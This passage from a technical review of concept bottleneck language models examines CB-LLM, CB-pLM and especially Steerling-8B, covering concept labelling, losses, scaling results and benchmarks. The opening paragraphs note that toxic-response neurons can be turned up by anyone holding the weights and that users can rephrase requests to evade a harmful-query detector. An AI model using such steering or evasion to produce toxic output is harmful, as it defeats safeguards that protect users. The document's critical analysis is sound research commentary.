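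The detection accuracy may also be lower in real conversations. If most of the harmful queries came from one of the two datasets and most of the benign ones from the other, a neuron could score almost perfectly by responding to the style of the dataset. A harder test would include harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests in polite, indirect language. It would also include users who rephrase a request until the harmful-query neuron stops responding.

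The response neurons can steer the chatbot towards harmful output as well as away from it. Sun and colleagues show this in their conference slides, adding that they don't want models to produce such content and only mean to demonstrate how easily one can control them. That ease also helps people with bad intentions. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can keep users from changing the neurons, but if it publishes the model, anyone who downloads it can set the toxic-response neuron to 100 or remove the rule meant to prevent this.

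Building a neuron for toxic responses also requires examples of them. The token loss trains the model to write these responses, so the training that creates the neuron also teaches the model what to write when somebody turns it on. A chatbot trained only on benign responses would have no examples from which to learn the difference between the two response neurons.

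## How can a model be trained with tens of thousands of concepts?

CB-LLM adds at most 14 concept neurons to Llama 3, an already trained model. Steerling-8B had 33,732 named concepts from the first step of training. Madsen and colleagues argue for starting this early because pretraining shapes a model's representations, while fine-tuning has to restructure existing ones. This is plausible, but they assume it. Their scaling experiments compare models trained with and without concepts, so they don't show whether adding concepts early works better than adding them late.

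Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, draw the opposite conclusion for image generators. They object that training from scratch takes a lot of compute and requires images that people have laboriously labelled with concepts, and propose two less demanding methods.

Labelling is a huge obstacle for text. Steerling-8B's training data has about 11 billion short passages. Asking a language model whether each of 33,732 concepts is present in each passage would take about 370 trillion questions. Steerling-8B also needs different losses from CB-LLM, whose concept loss assumes that every text has exactly one label.

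### Known and unknown concepts

Steerling-8B's basic design comes from Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*. Ismail and Adebayo later worked on Steerling-8B too. They divide a generator into the layers before the bottleneck, the bottleneck itself, and the layers after it. The bottleneck has one channel for known concepts, which have names and labels, and an unlabelled channel for "unknown" concepts:

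input → (known concepts, unknown concepts) → output

The design can be used with different kinds of generator. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* applies it to generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, which are best known for producing images. In a workshop version of the paper, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) reported that steering through the bottleneck outperformed several baselines in all three.

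Training combines the generator's usual loss with a concept loss and an orthogonality loss. The orthogonality loss is meant to stop the unknown channel from simply repeating what the known channel contains. It does so by lowering the cosine similarity between the two channels' lists of numbers, k and u:

cos(k, u) = (k · u) / (length of k × length of u)

If k is (2, 0) and u is (1, 1), the similarity is 2 / (2 × 1.41), or about 0.71. If u is (0, 1) instead, the two are at right angles and the similarity is 0.

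Channels at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose k is (2, 0) in sports texts and (−2, 0) in business texts, while u is (0, 1) in sports texts and (0, −1) in business texts. The similarity is 0 for every text, but u alone is enough to identify the topic, so bypass is still possible.

### Proteins as text

The first large test of this design on a language model used proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are only about 20 common kinds, so researchers can write a protein as a string of letters and train a language model on such strings. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) trained CB-pLM, a family of these models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. The models learn by filling in hidden amino acids. A linear layer connects the concepts to the predicted tokens, as in CB-LLM.

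Ismail and colleagues call these the largest concept bottleneck models trained so far. CB-LLM, presented at the same conference, used base models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the claim holds only for models trained with concepts from the start.

CB-pLM has 718 concepts. A preprint of the paper, *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), explains how a single loss handles all of them, although some are yes/no categories and others are quantities. It rescales every quantity to between 0 and 1 and then penalises the squared errors:

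L_concept = the average of (c_i − ĉ_i)²

where c_i is the true value of concept i and ĉ_i is the model's value. Many proteins lack some of the labels. If a protein's weight is known but its function isn't, only the error on the weight counts, so the model doesn't learn that an unrecorded function is absent.

Ismail and colleagues tested control on 14 properties that a program can compute from the protein sequence. They changed the concept values and measured the resulting proteins, and report that the desired values changed three times as much as with the baselines. This shows that the bottleneck gives more control than the alternatives, but not that a designer can set a property to any value.

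Such properties are much easier to label than ideas in prose. For example, one common measure of how strongly a protein repels water averages fixed scores for its amino acids. Isoleucine scores 4.5, alanine 1.8 and lysine −3.9, so a chain of these three scores (4.5 + 1.8 − 3.9) / 3 = 0.8. The calculation is free, almost instant and gives everyone the same answer. It also works on proteins the model has just written, so the control test doesn't need a classifier. CB-LLM's steered reviews were scored by a classifier that degraded text could fool.

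No such formula exists for sarcasm or state elections. Even in CB-pLM, the 14 properties in the control test are only about 2% of the concepts. Some of the others could be hard to confirm in a new protein without experiments.

### Building a list of concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that suited a general language model. CB-LLM's classes were too few and too narrow, single words from a dictionary couldn't express longer ideas, and features from sparse autoencoders might not mean anything to people. They therefore built Atlas, a labelling system that derives its concepts from the training text.

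Atlas starts with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and computer code. It divides them into 44 million chunks of consecutive sentences, each about 150 tokens long, or about 256 for mathematics and code. It labels chunks rather than whole documents because a long document can contain several unrelated topics.

The language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct then describes each chunk with 10 to 15 short tags. For a passage about catching rare Pokémon in a video game, the tags include "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide", as well as "technical" for its tone. The model can choose any tags it likes, so nobody has to ask it about each concept separately. Madsen and colleagues chose this model largely because it kept to the required format. With 44 million chunks, a 1% failure rate would spoil 440,000 answers.

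This step produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them different. Many meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Atlas reduces them to a list of concepts as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups.
3. A language model rates how well the tags in each group belong together, and Atlas discards about 17,000 groups with low ratings.
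4. The language model gives each remaining group a short name and a one-sentence description.
5. Atlas merges groups with nearly the same meaning, repeating the process until few are left to merge.

The final list has 33,732 entries. About 33,600 describe content. The others cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to safety, and Madsen and colleagues added them from separate lists. Science accounts for 38% of the entries, and technology and the social sciences account for 15% each. These shares reflect the texts Atlas started with, so a list built from novels would have a very different mix of subjects.

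Running a 24-billion-parameter model on all the training data would have been expensive, so Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller annotator, based on an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 2.3 million of the chunks that already had tags. The annotator computes one embedding per chunk and compares it with an embedding for each content concept. CB-LLM's classifiers used a similar method to avoid asking millions of questions. The trained annotator then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

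### How good are the labels?

Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each label was to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the concepts predicted by the annotator 2.94. Human raters gave somewhat higher scores on small samples of the tags and concepts.

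The annotator's labels matter most because Steerling-8B learns from them, and they are clearly the weakest of the three. With a rating of 2.94, many of the labels could also be for concepts that a passage only touches on. A chunk that briefly mentions a referee during a court case might get the label "sport", and the neuron for "sport" would learn to activate on that chunk.

These ratings only cover concepts that the annotator assigned, not those it missed. Missing labels also make it harder to train the annotator. If Mistral wrote no tag about elections for a chunk, the chunk may not mention elections, or Mistral may have left them out. Madsen and colleagues therefore train the annotator with a method that treats missing labels as unknown rather than negative. They also include extra examples of rare concepts.

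A language model could also give a convincing name to a group of tags that have nothing meaningful in common, and a second language model might well accept that name. Madsen and colleagues checked for this with a two-part human study.

They first collected words that were unusually common in the chunks labelled with each concept. For a word w and a concept c, they computed

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

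the word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency in all chunks. Suppose that "striker" makes up 0.1% of the words in football chunks but only 0.001% of all words. Its lift is 100, while a word like "the" has a lift of about 1.

Nine people looked at such word lists for 100 concepts, wrote a name for each list they saw, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated 55% of the lists as recognisable, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent or noisy. (These are shares of 303 responses, since several people rated each list.)

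In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. They didn't know where a name came from and never rated names they had written themselves. Some names were distractors taken from other concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| A person in the first part of the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
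| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The higher score for the Atlas names is more impressive because the human names had an advantage. People wrote the human names while looking at the same word lists, whereas the language model had named groups of tags. The raters gave distractors low scores, so they weren't simply accepting any plausible name.

But 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the list, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the study certifies every concept. The study took its word lists from labelled chunks, not from Steerling-8B, so it shows that many labels have understandable names, but not whether the corresponding neurons in the finished model match those names.

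### Filling in hidden words

Steerling-8B uses masked diffusion, unlike most language models, which write from left to right. During training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens with a "hidden" marker, and the model predicts the missing ones. Given "The [hidden] scored a late [hidden]", it should give high probabilities to "striker" and "goal". The language-modelling loss is the average of −log P(correct token) over the hidden positions, much like CB-LLM's token loss.

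The model writes by starting with a block of hidden positions and filling them in over several steps, often more than one position at a time. Steerling-8B uses blocks of 64 tokens. Each position can use information from both sides within its block, but only from earlier blocks outside it, so the model can store its work on finished blocks instead of repeating it.

Madsen and colleagues prefer diffusion partly because a concept often takes several words to express. A model that writes from left to right has to produce "ranked" before the rest of "ranked-choice ballot counting", while a diffusion model can work on the whole phrase together. If someone turns up a concept, a diffusion model can also express it anywhere in the block, instead of starting with the next word. And because words were hidden throughout the model's training, hiding an input word is a valid way to measure that word's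 effect.

Diffusion also helps with the review that praises the staff before complaining about the steak. When Steerling-8B processes the word "lovely", it can use the later words about the steak if they are visible and in the same block.

Concept neurons do not require diffusion. Madsen and colleagues also trained left-to-right models with the same concept module, and the interpretability measures of these models also improved with more computation. There are good arguments that diffusion has advantages for longer phrases, but establishing this would require directly comparing how well the two kinds of model express such concepts.

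### Splitting the hidden state

CB-LLM computes a new list of concept values and unlabelled values and sends that list to the output layer. Steerling-8B instead splits the hidden state h into three parts of the same length:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the part from known concepts, û is the part from unknown concepts, and ε is the residual left over from the other two. û and ε make up the unlabelled channel.

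Each known concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and its own list of numbers, called its embedding. The known part is the sum of the embeddings, each multiplied by its concept's activation:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + k_nK_n

The unknown part works the same way, but nobody names its concepts or labels them in the data. Steerling-8B has about 101,000 unknown concepts, three for each known one. Storing a full embedding for each would take a lot of space, so the model builds the embeddings from a smaller set of shared patterns, which takes about a fifteenth as many numbers.

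For "The striker scored a late", suppose again that the hidden state is (2, 1). The known concepts are "sport", with activation 0.9 and embedding (2, 0), and "player transfers", with activation 0.1 and embedding (0, 1). Then

- the known part is 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.1)
- the unknown part is (0.1, 0.7), an invented value
- the residual is (2, 1) − (1.8, 0.1) − (0.1, 0.7) = (0.1, 0.2)

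The output layer is linear, so we can multiply each part separately by a token's stored list and add up the results. With the same lists as before, (1.5, 1) for "goal" and (0.5, 1) for "fee", this gives:

| Token | From sport | From player transfers | From unknown concepts | From the residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 4 |
| "fee" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |

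The contributions always add up exactly to the logit, even if the model fails to detect sport. Suppose the activation of "sport" were 0 instead of 0.9. The known part would be (0, 0.1) and the residual would grow to (1.9, 0.2), so their sum with the unknown part would still be (2, 1). "Goal" would get the same logit, but most of it would now come from the residual.

As long as the residual makes up for every error, the concept module passes on the original hidden state unchanged, so an exact split is not evidence that the model relies on its concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off parts of the residual during training so that the model can't rely on it. They also tried removing the residual altogether, but that made the model too much worse at its main task.

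Each concept has its own embedding, which is why the researchers write that the module avoids superposition by construction. This is true in the sense that nobody has to search for the concepts afterwards. But around 135,000 embeddings can't all be at right angles in a hidden state with only thousands of entries. Some have to overlap, so turning up one concept can also favour words associated with another.

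### From passage labels to single tokens

Steerling-8B computes a value for every concept at every position, but its labels only describe whole chunks. If a chunk has the label "sport", some part of it is probably about sport, but the label doesn't say which words are responsible. Madsen and colleagues handle this by treating each activation as the probability that the concept is present at that token. The probability that it appears at least once in the chunk is then

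1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × … × (1 − k_T)

where k₁ to k_T are the activations of one concept at the hidden positions in the chunk. For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, we multiply the chances that the concept is absent from each token, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.928.

The concept loss compares this number with the label. If the chunk has the label "sport", the loss is −log 0.928, or about 0.07. If it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.072, or about 2.6. One strongly active token is enough to keep the loss low when the label is present, so the sport concept doesn't have to be active on every "the" in a match report.

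However, a positive label doesn't require any token to be strongly active. If a chunk has 150 hidden tokens with an activation of 0.02 each, the formula gives a probability of 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, that the concept is absent from all of them, and therefore about 95% that it is present. A model can thus lower the concept loss by finding the few relevant words or by spreading weak activations over the whole passage, so a token's activation may not show which word expresses the concept.

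Missing labels cause a different problem, because Steerling-8B's concept loss treats every concept without a label as absent. If the annotator overlooks sport in a chunk about a football club's finances, training pushes the sport activation down at every hidden position. CB-pLM's concept loss instead ignores concepts whose value is unknown. Madsen and colleagues took care with missing labels when training the annotator, but not when training Steerling-8B on its labels.

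The loss also gives each concept the same weight, however rare it is. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related model of single cells in which one concept gets nearly five times the normal weight to compensate for an imbalance in the data. Imbalance is much harder to avoid with more than 33,000 concepts, most of which are absent from any given passage.

### Keeping the unknown part separate

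Two further losses train the unknown part. The full training loss is

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

where L_LM is the language-modelling loss and the λs set the weights of the others.

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, trains the unknown part to represent whatever the known concepts leave out. We compute its target from the true labels instead of the model's activations. In the example, suppose the chunk has the label "sport" but not "player transfers". The true known part is 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 0), so the unknown part should be (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). The unknown part is actually (0.1, 0.7), so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If the unknown part matched its target and the known part matched the labels, the residual would be zero.

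The independence loss, L_indep, has the same purpose as the orthogonality loss in the earlier generators, but it looks at many tokens together. It measures whether entries of the known part tend to rise and fall with entries of the unknown part:

L_indep is proportional to the sum of cov(k̂_i, û_j)² over all pairs of entries i and j

Cov stands for covariance, which is zero if two numbers show no linear relationship. In the earlier example, the known part was (2, 0) for sport and (−2, 0) for business, and the unknown part was (0, 1) for sport and (0, −1) for business. The cosine similarity was always 0, but the first entry of the known part always had the same sign as the second entry of the unknown part. If both topics are equally common, the covariance of these two entries is 2, and the loss penalises it.

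Unlike CB-LLM, this method doesn't use a classifier that the unlabelled channel could learn to fool. But it detects only linear relationships, so the earlier example of two units whose product reveals the topic would go undetected. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is what they need, because the output layer is also linear. That makes sense for dividing a logit into contributions, but it doesn't rule out bypass. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* tests kernel-based alternatives, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, but it tests them on a model of cells, not text.

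The two losses can also conflict. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) in sports texts and (−2, −1) in business texts, and the known concepts supply (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The reconstruction loss then pushes the unknown part towards (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the independence loss penalises that pattern. Madsen and colleagues let both losses adjust only the unknown part, so neither can change the hidden state or the embeddings of the known concepts. The conflict would disappear if the language-modelling loss moved the embedding of "sport" towards (2, 1). Otherwise, some information about sport remains in the unknown part or the residual.

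### Withdrawing the true labels

At the start of training, the concept activations are more or less random, so an output layer that used them immediately would learn from noise. Madsen and colleagues therefore begin by replacing the known part with the sum of the labeled concepts' embeddings, a method called teacher forcing. They also replace the unknown part with its target. The two replacements add up to the hidden state, so the output layer can learn from that while the concept module is still being trained.

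They then gradually make the replacements less frequent. For the known concepts, the share of training steps with true labels falls from 100% to 50%. When the share fell below 50% in small tests, the concepts' embeddings matched their names less well.

Training the output layer on true labels also reduces leakage, as it did in Koh and colleagues' separately trained bird model. The effect is weaker in Steerling-8B because its output layer still learns from the model's own activations in the other half of cases.

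The drawback is that the model has no true labels when it writes. The annotator also saw the complete passage, including the words the model has to predict, so a label such as "ballot counting" can give the output layer a hint about those words that it won't have in use. The cell model in *When Covariance Is Not Enough* avoids this by never giving the true concepts to the part that produces the output. Its later layers train on the same kind of input they will receive in use, but this loses the protection against leakage.

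### What went wrong in the full training run

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, on 320 processors for about 21 days. They had tested many of their choices on models with about 1 billion parameters, but some problems appeared only in the full run.

One problem was the share of hidden tokens. It was random at each step, but its average rose from 20% to 80% during training because this had worked slightly better in small tests. When the average reached about 50%, the model's scores on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning began to fall. With most of the tokens hidden, the model had little context to learn from. Madsen and colleagues tested this explanation by training the final model a little further in two ways. Its score on the knowledge benchmark fell again when a large share of tokens was hidden, but recovered when the share was spread evenly from 0%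 to 100%.

The known and unknown parts also became entangled. Their measured dependence stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the last third, when the masking was heavy and the model had to rely more on its own concept activations. Madsen and colleagues attribute the entanglement to this combination, but their evidence is mainly that the changes happened at the same time, so either one alone might have caused it.

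They addressed these problems in mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens of training. They spread the masking rates evenly, added more mathematics and code, and made the model rely less on true labels. They also added a phase that trained the model to respond to steering. Until then, training had used only concepts that belonged to the text, and the model often responded badly when someone added one from outside.

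## What does the design cost, and how much of the output runs through concepts?

Steerling-8B scores lower on standard tests than most of the open models that Guide Labs compared it with. Its concepts may be one reason, but it also had less computing power than those models, and the masking schedule hurt it during training. Isolating the effect of the concepts requires two models that differ in nothing else, and Guide Labs trained such pairs only at smaller sizes. Guide Labs' post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls interpretability a "fixed tax", a small overhead that stays constant as models grow.

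### Small models with and without concepts

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The sizes ran from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. For each of the four families, they estimated the lowest loss that a given amount of computing can buy:

1. They fixed a compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations.
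2. They trained four to six models of different sizes on it. Smaller models got more text, so that each model used about the same budget.
3. They plotted the loss against the logarithm of the model's size and fitted a parabola. A model that is too small can't make full use of its text and one that is too large sees too little text, so the best size is at the bottom of the curve.
4. They repeated this for four budgets and fitted a power law to the four lowest losses, L = a × C^α, where C is the budget.

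The exponent α is negative. If α is −0.060, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or 0.87, so the loss falls by 13%.

They also fitted a second formula to all the models at once:

L = L_floor + A / P^p + B / D^q

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, p and q are fitted numbers. L_floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The table gives the results with 90% intervals.

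| Family | Exponent α | Interval | L_floor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 1.857 | 1.522 to 1.928 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 1.193 | 0.490 to 1.587 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 2.658 | 1.950 to 2.839 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 1.942 | 0.137 to 2.471 |

The best model size also grows faster in models with concepts. For left-to-right models, the exponent for size rises from 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) to 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698). For diffusion models, it rises from 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) to 0.686, but that interval includes 0.686, so the difference could be noise.

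### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount, and that the penalty for interpretability therefore doesn't grow with scale. If both power laws held at every budget, this fixed shift would make the penalty shrink and eventually turn into an advantage. The loss with concepts would fall relative to the loss without them by about 2% for every tenfold increase in computing in left-to-right models, and by about 4% in diffusion models.

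That is implausible, and Madsen and colleagues don't believe it either. They attribute the steeper slopes to the size of the concept library, which is the same for every model. In a model with 10 million parameters, the module accounts for 89% of the total. By their formula for compute, it also nearly triples the operations per token, so with the same compute budget the model is trained on only about a third as much text. The smallest models with concepts therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look unusually fast.

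This explanation is convincing, but it means that the measured slopes combine the handicap of the small models with whatever performance a large model loses to concepts. The floors are also hard to interpret. They should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, and a concept module can't make the same text more predictable. Yet the estimated floor drops by about 0.7 in both kinds of model when one is added, probably because the data don't determine it well. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

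The study also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets without concepts run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 17, and those with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations but has no counterpart without concepts, so the paired comparison ends at 10²⁰, about 1/760 of Steerling-8B's budget.

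Within that range, there is no sign that concepts hurt performance more in larger models, though many researchers expected interpretability to do so. This result doesn't show how much better an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would be.

### The forecast for Steerling-8B

When Madsen and colleagues extended the simple power law fitted to diffusion models with concepts to Steerling-8B's budget, it predicted a loss of about 2.25. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61, which was closer to the actual loss of 2.72.

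The second forecast is quite good for a budget about 250 times larger than any in the fit. The error of 0.11 means that Steerling-8B gives the correct token roughly 10% less probability than forecast, on geometric average. Differences in training could explain some of the error. The small models were trained only on real web text with evenly spread masking rates, while Steerling-8B was also trained on synthetic text, papers and code, and started with the masking schedule that later caused problems.

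Predicting the loss of a model with concepts doesn't show how much the concepts raise that loss, though. That would require the same forecast for a model without concepts, and preferably training such a model.

The absolute losses also depend on the measurement method. A diffusion model can fill in the words of a text in many orders, so researchers estimate its loss by hiding random tokens. Madsen and colleagues tried four reasonable ways of doing this on the same diffusion models without concepts. The estimated floor ranged from 1.91 to 3.35, and the loss exponent from −0.039 to −0.071. The exponent's range is wider than the shift they attribute to the concept module. Comparing two diffusion models is still fair if both use the same method, as theirs do, but we can't compare these losses with those of left-to-right models or of diffusion models in other papers.

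### Parameters and the length of the list

The module's share of the parameters falls as models grow, from 89% at 10 million parameters to 38% at 200 million, 12% at 1.5 billion and 4% at 8 billion.

We can reconstruct the last figure. Steerling-8B's hidden state has 4,096 entries. Each known concept needs one list of that length to detect it and another to add it to the output:

33,732 × 2 × 4,096 ≈ 276 million parameters

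The unknown concepts are three times as numerous but share their patterns, so they add only about 54 million parameters. The two sets of concepts together account for 330 million of the model's 8.4 billion parameters.

The share falls because the number of concepts stays fixed while the rest of the model grows. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. With the present design, a million known concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, which would double the size of Steerling-8B. If the known concepts shared patterns, as the unknown concepts do, they would need far fewer parameters but might be less distinct.

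### Benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven tests. They report that each of the six used 2 to 16 times as much computing as Steerling-8B, which comes within about 10% of the six models' average. LLaDA is the most similar of the six, because it also writes by masked diffusion. Scores are percentages. The third column leaves out GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and a harder maths test. The last column is from a separate comparison on six tests, after further training to follow instructions.

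| Model | Seven tests | Without maths | GSM8K | Instruction versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 44.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 13.1 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 17.4 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 46.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 48.7 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 67.5 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores 11% below the six models' average of 57.8 on the seven tests. It beats two of them, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and scores 17% below the average of the other four.

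Steerling-8B leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of the two maths tests, and without them both models score higher. Before mid-training, Steerling-8B solved 14% of the GSM8K problems, and the extra maths in mid-training raised this to 44%. The lead therefore has more to do with the choice of training data than with the design.

After instruction training, Steerling-8B falls further behind. It scores 26% below the average of the five models in that comparison and 39% below LLaDA.

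We can't attribute these differences to the concepts, because the models also differ in data, computing and training methods. Madsen and colleagues also took most of the other models' scores from published reports, which may have used different test settings. On one science test, for example, OLMo 2 scores 79.8% and all the others score between 46% and 53%, which looks more like a difference in format than in knowledge. The comparison shows only that a model with more than 33,000 built-in concepts can reach the level of ordinary open models from around 2023.

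### Why the cost might be low

The concept module's three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the module doesn't have to change the output when the model runs. Training with concepts can still make the model worse, because the extra losses shape the hidden states and the model has to work with parts of the residual missing. But the named concepts never have to carry all the information the model uses.

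Madsen and colleagues tested a stricter design, without the residual, on a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Its loss was also clearly higher from the start and stayed higher.

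Even this model kept its unknown concepts. A bottleneck with only named concepts would probably reduce performance much more, for the same reason that the four-neuron news writer couldn't write. The unlabelled channel is therefore why Steerling-8B loses little performance and also why it is only partly interpretable.

### Labelling and running the model

Pretraining took about 161,000 processor-hours, not counting the labelling of the data.

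Once the annotator exists, labelling takes little computing. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, so running the 0.6-billion-parameter annotator on 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, a little over 2% of the computing that went into Steerling-8B. The larger language model that wrote the original tags probably added less than that, because it processed far less text. The work of building and checking the list of concepts is harder to estimate, and a company that wanted more detailed concepts for law or medicine would have to repeat some of it.

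Running the model with the module also takes only 3% to 4% more operations per token, by the formula that Madsen and colleagues use for training. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the released model on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia.

Two design choices that concept neurons don't require also add computing time and storage. In the benchmark tests, the instruction version of the model filled in one position at a time, so a block of 64 tokens took 64 steps. It could fill in several at once, but this may reduce quality. The index that links outputs to similar training texts takes up 808 gigabytes.

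### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues also measured whether the concept module does what they designed it to do, and whether it does so better in larger models. They used four measures:

- Concept loss: how far the concept activations are from the labels of passages that the model didn't see in training. Lower is better.
- Independence loss: how strongly the known part and the unknown part rise and fall together. Lower is better.
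- Concept contribution: the share of the logits that comes from the known and unknown parts instead of the residual. Higher is better.
- Known concept alignment: how well the tokens that a concept favours most match its name, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5. Higher is better.

The researchers fitted two formulas to the small diffusion models with concepts and extrapolated both to Steerling-8B. One formula uses only the compute budget, and the other takes model size and the amount of training text as separate inputs.

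| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improved with more compute, in left-to-right models as well as diffusion models. Guide Labs reports in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that larger models learn concepts more reliably and separate them more cleanly, and that more training text brings the concepts closer to their human labels. The company contrasts this with the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

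The trends are real but noisy. Among the small models, the amount of computing alone explains between 49% and 75% of the variation. Using model size and the amount of text separately raises this to between 62% and 94%, but doesn't always improve the forecast. For the independence loss, the formula based on computing alone predicted a worse result than was measured, while the formula based on size and text predicted a much better one. Madsen and colleagues report that this loss turned out better than predicted, which is true only for the formula based on computing alone.

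Steerling-8B's own training doesn't fully fit the pattern. Its alignment score peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then declined, even though training continued on more text. Its concept loss rose slightly after an early drop. The changing masking rates and the gradual withdrawal of the true labels may have caused both changes, so they don't refute the trend. But they show that more text isn't enough if the rest of the training goes wrong.

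All four measures also cover only the last step of the model. A larger model may have a tidier concept module, but it also has more layers before that module that aren't measured. Ordinary models have no concept module, so the results only compare interpretable models with each other.

### What a concept loss of 0.002 means

Most of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, and correctly predicting their absence is easy, so a loss of 0.002 does not mean the predictions are almost perfect.

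In a test on held-out text, the annotator assigned about eight concepts to each passage. Suppose a model ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, or about 0.00024. For the eight concepts that are present, its loss would be −log 0.00024, or about 8.3 each. For all the others, it would be about 0.00024 each. The average is

(8 × 8.3 + 33,724 × 0.00024) / 33,732 ≈ 0.0022

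This also rounds to 0.002. A model that knew how common each concept is could do still better without looking at the passage.

So the published value doesn't show how well Steerling-8B detects concepts. The model may detect them well, and the loss fell as the small models grew, which suggests that they learned something. But to judge a single activation, a reader also needs to know what share of active concepts are really present and what share of present concepts the model misses. As the 1% error rate example showed, even very accurate neurons can produce mostly false detections when there are this many of them.

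The annotator's labels are another limit, since a model could match them perfectly and still report concepts that a passage barely touches on.

### Independence in a straight line

The independence loss detects only linear relationships, so it can miss a dependence even when one number completely determines the other. Suppose an entry of the known part is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and an entry of the unknown part is always its square. As the first entry goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the second falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1. The fall and the rise cancel, so the covariance is zero.

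The value of 1.550 is hard to interpret for a different reason. The loss uses squared covariances, which depend on the size of the entries. If every entry in both parts were twice as large, the loss would be 16 times as large, though the relationship between the parts would be the same. Nobody can therefore tell from 1.550 alone whether it is good or bad. One can compare values before and after a change to the same model, as Madsen and colleagues do for the fall from 1.907 to 1.546 in mid-training, but only if the entries stay about the same size. The rise to 2.863 after instruction training does suggest that the two parts overlap more in the version that people would use as a chatbot.

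### How much comes from named concepts?

Concept contribution is the measure that bears most directly on the promise of the design. For a token y, it is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the logit of y, and the bars mean that negative contributions count as positive. Steerling-8B averages 0.876. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, gives a figure of over 84% for an earlier measurement and presents it as evidence that the model uses its concepts.

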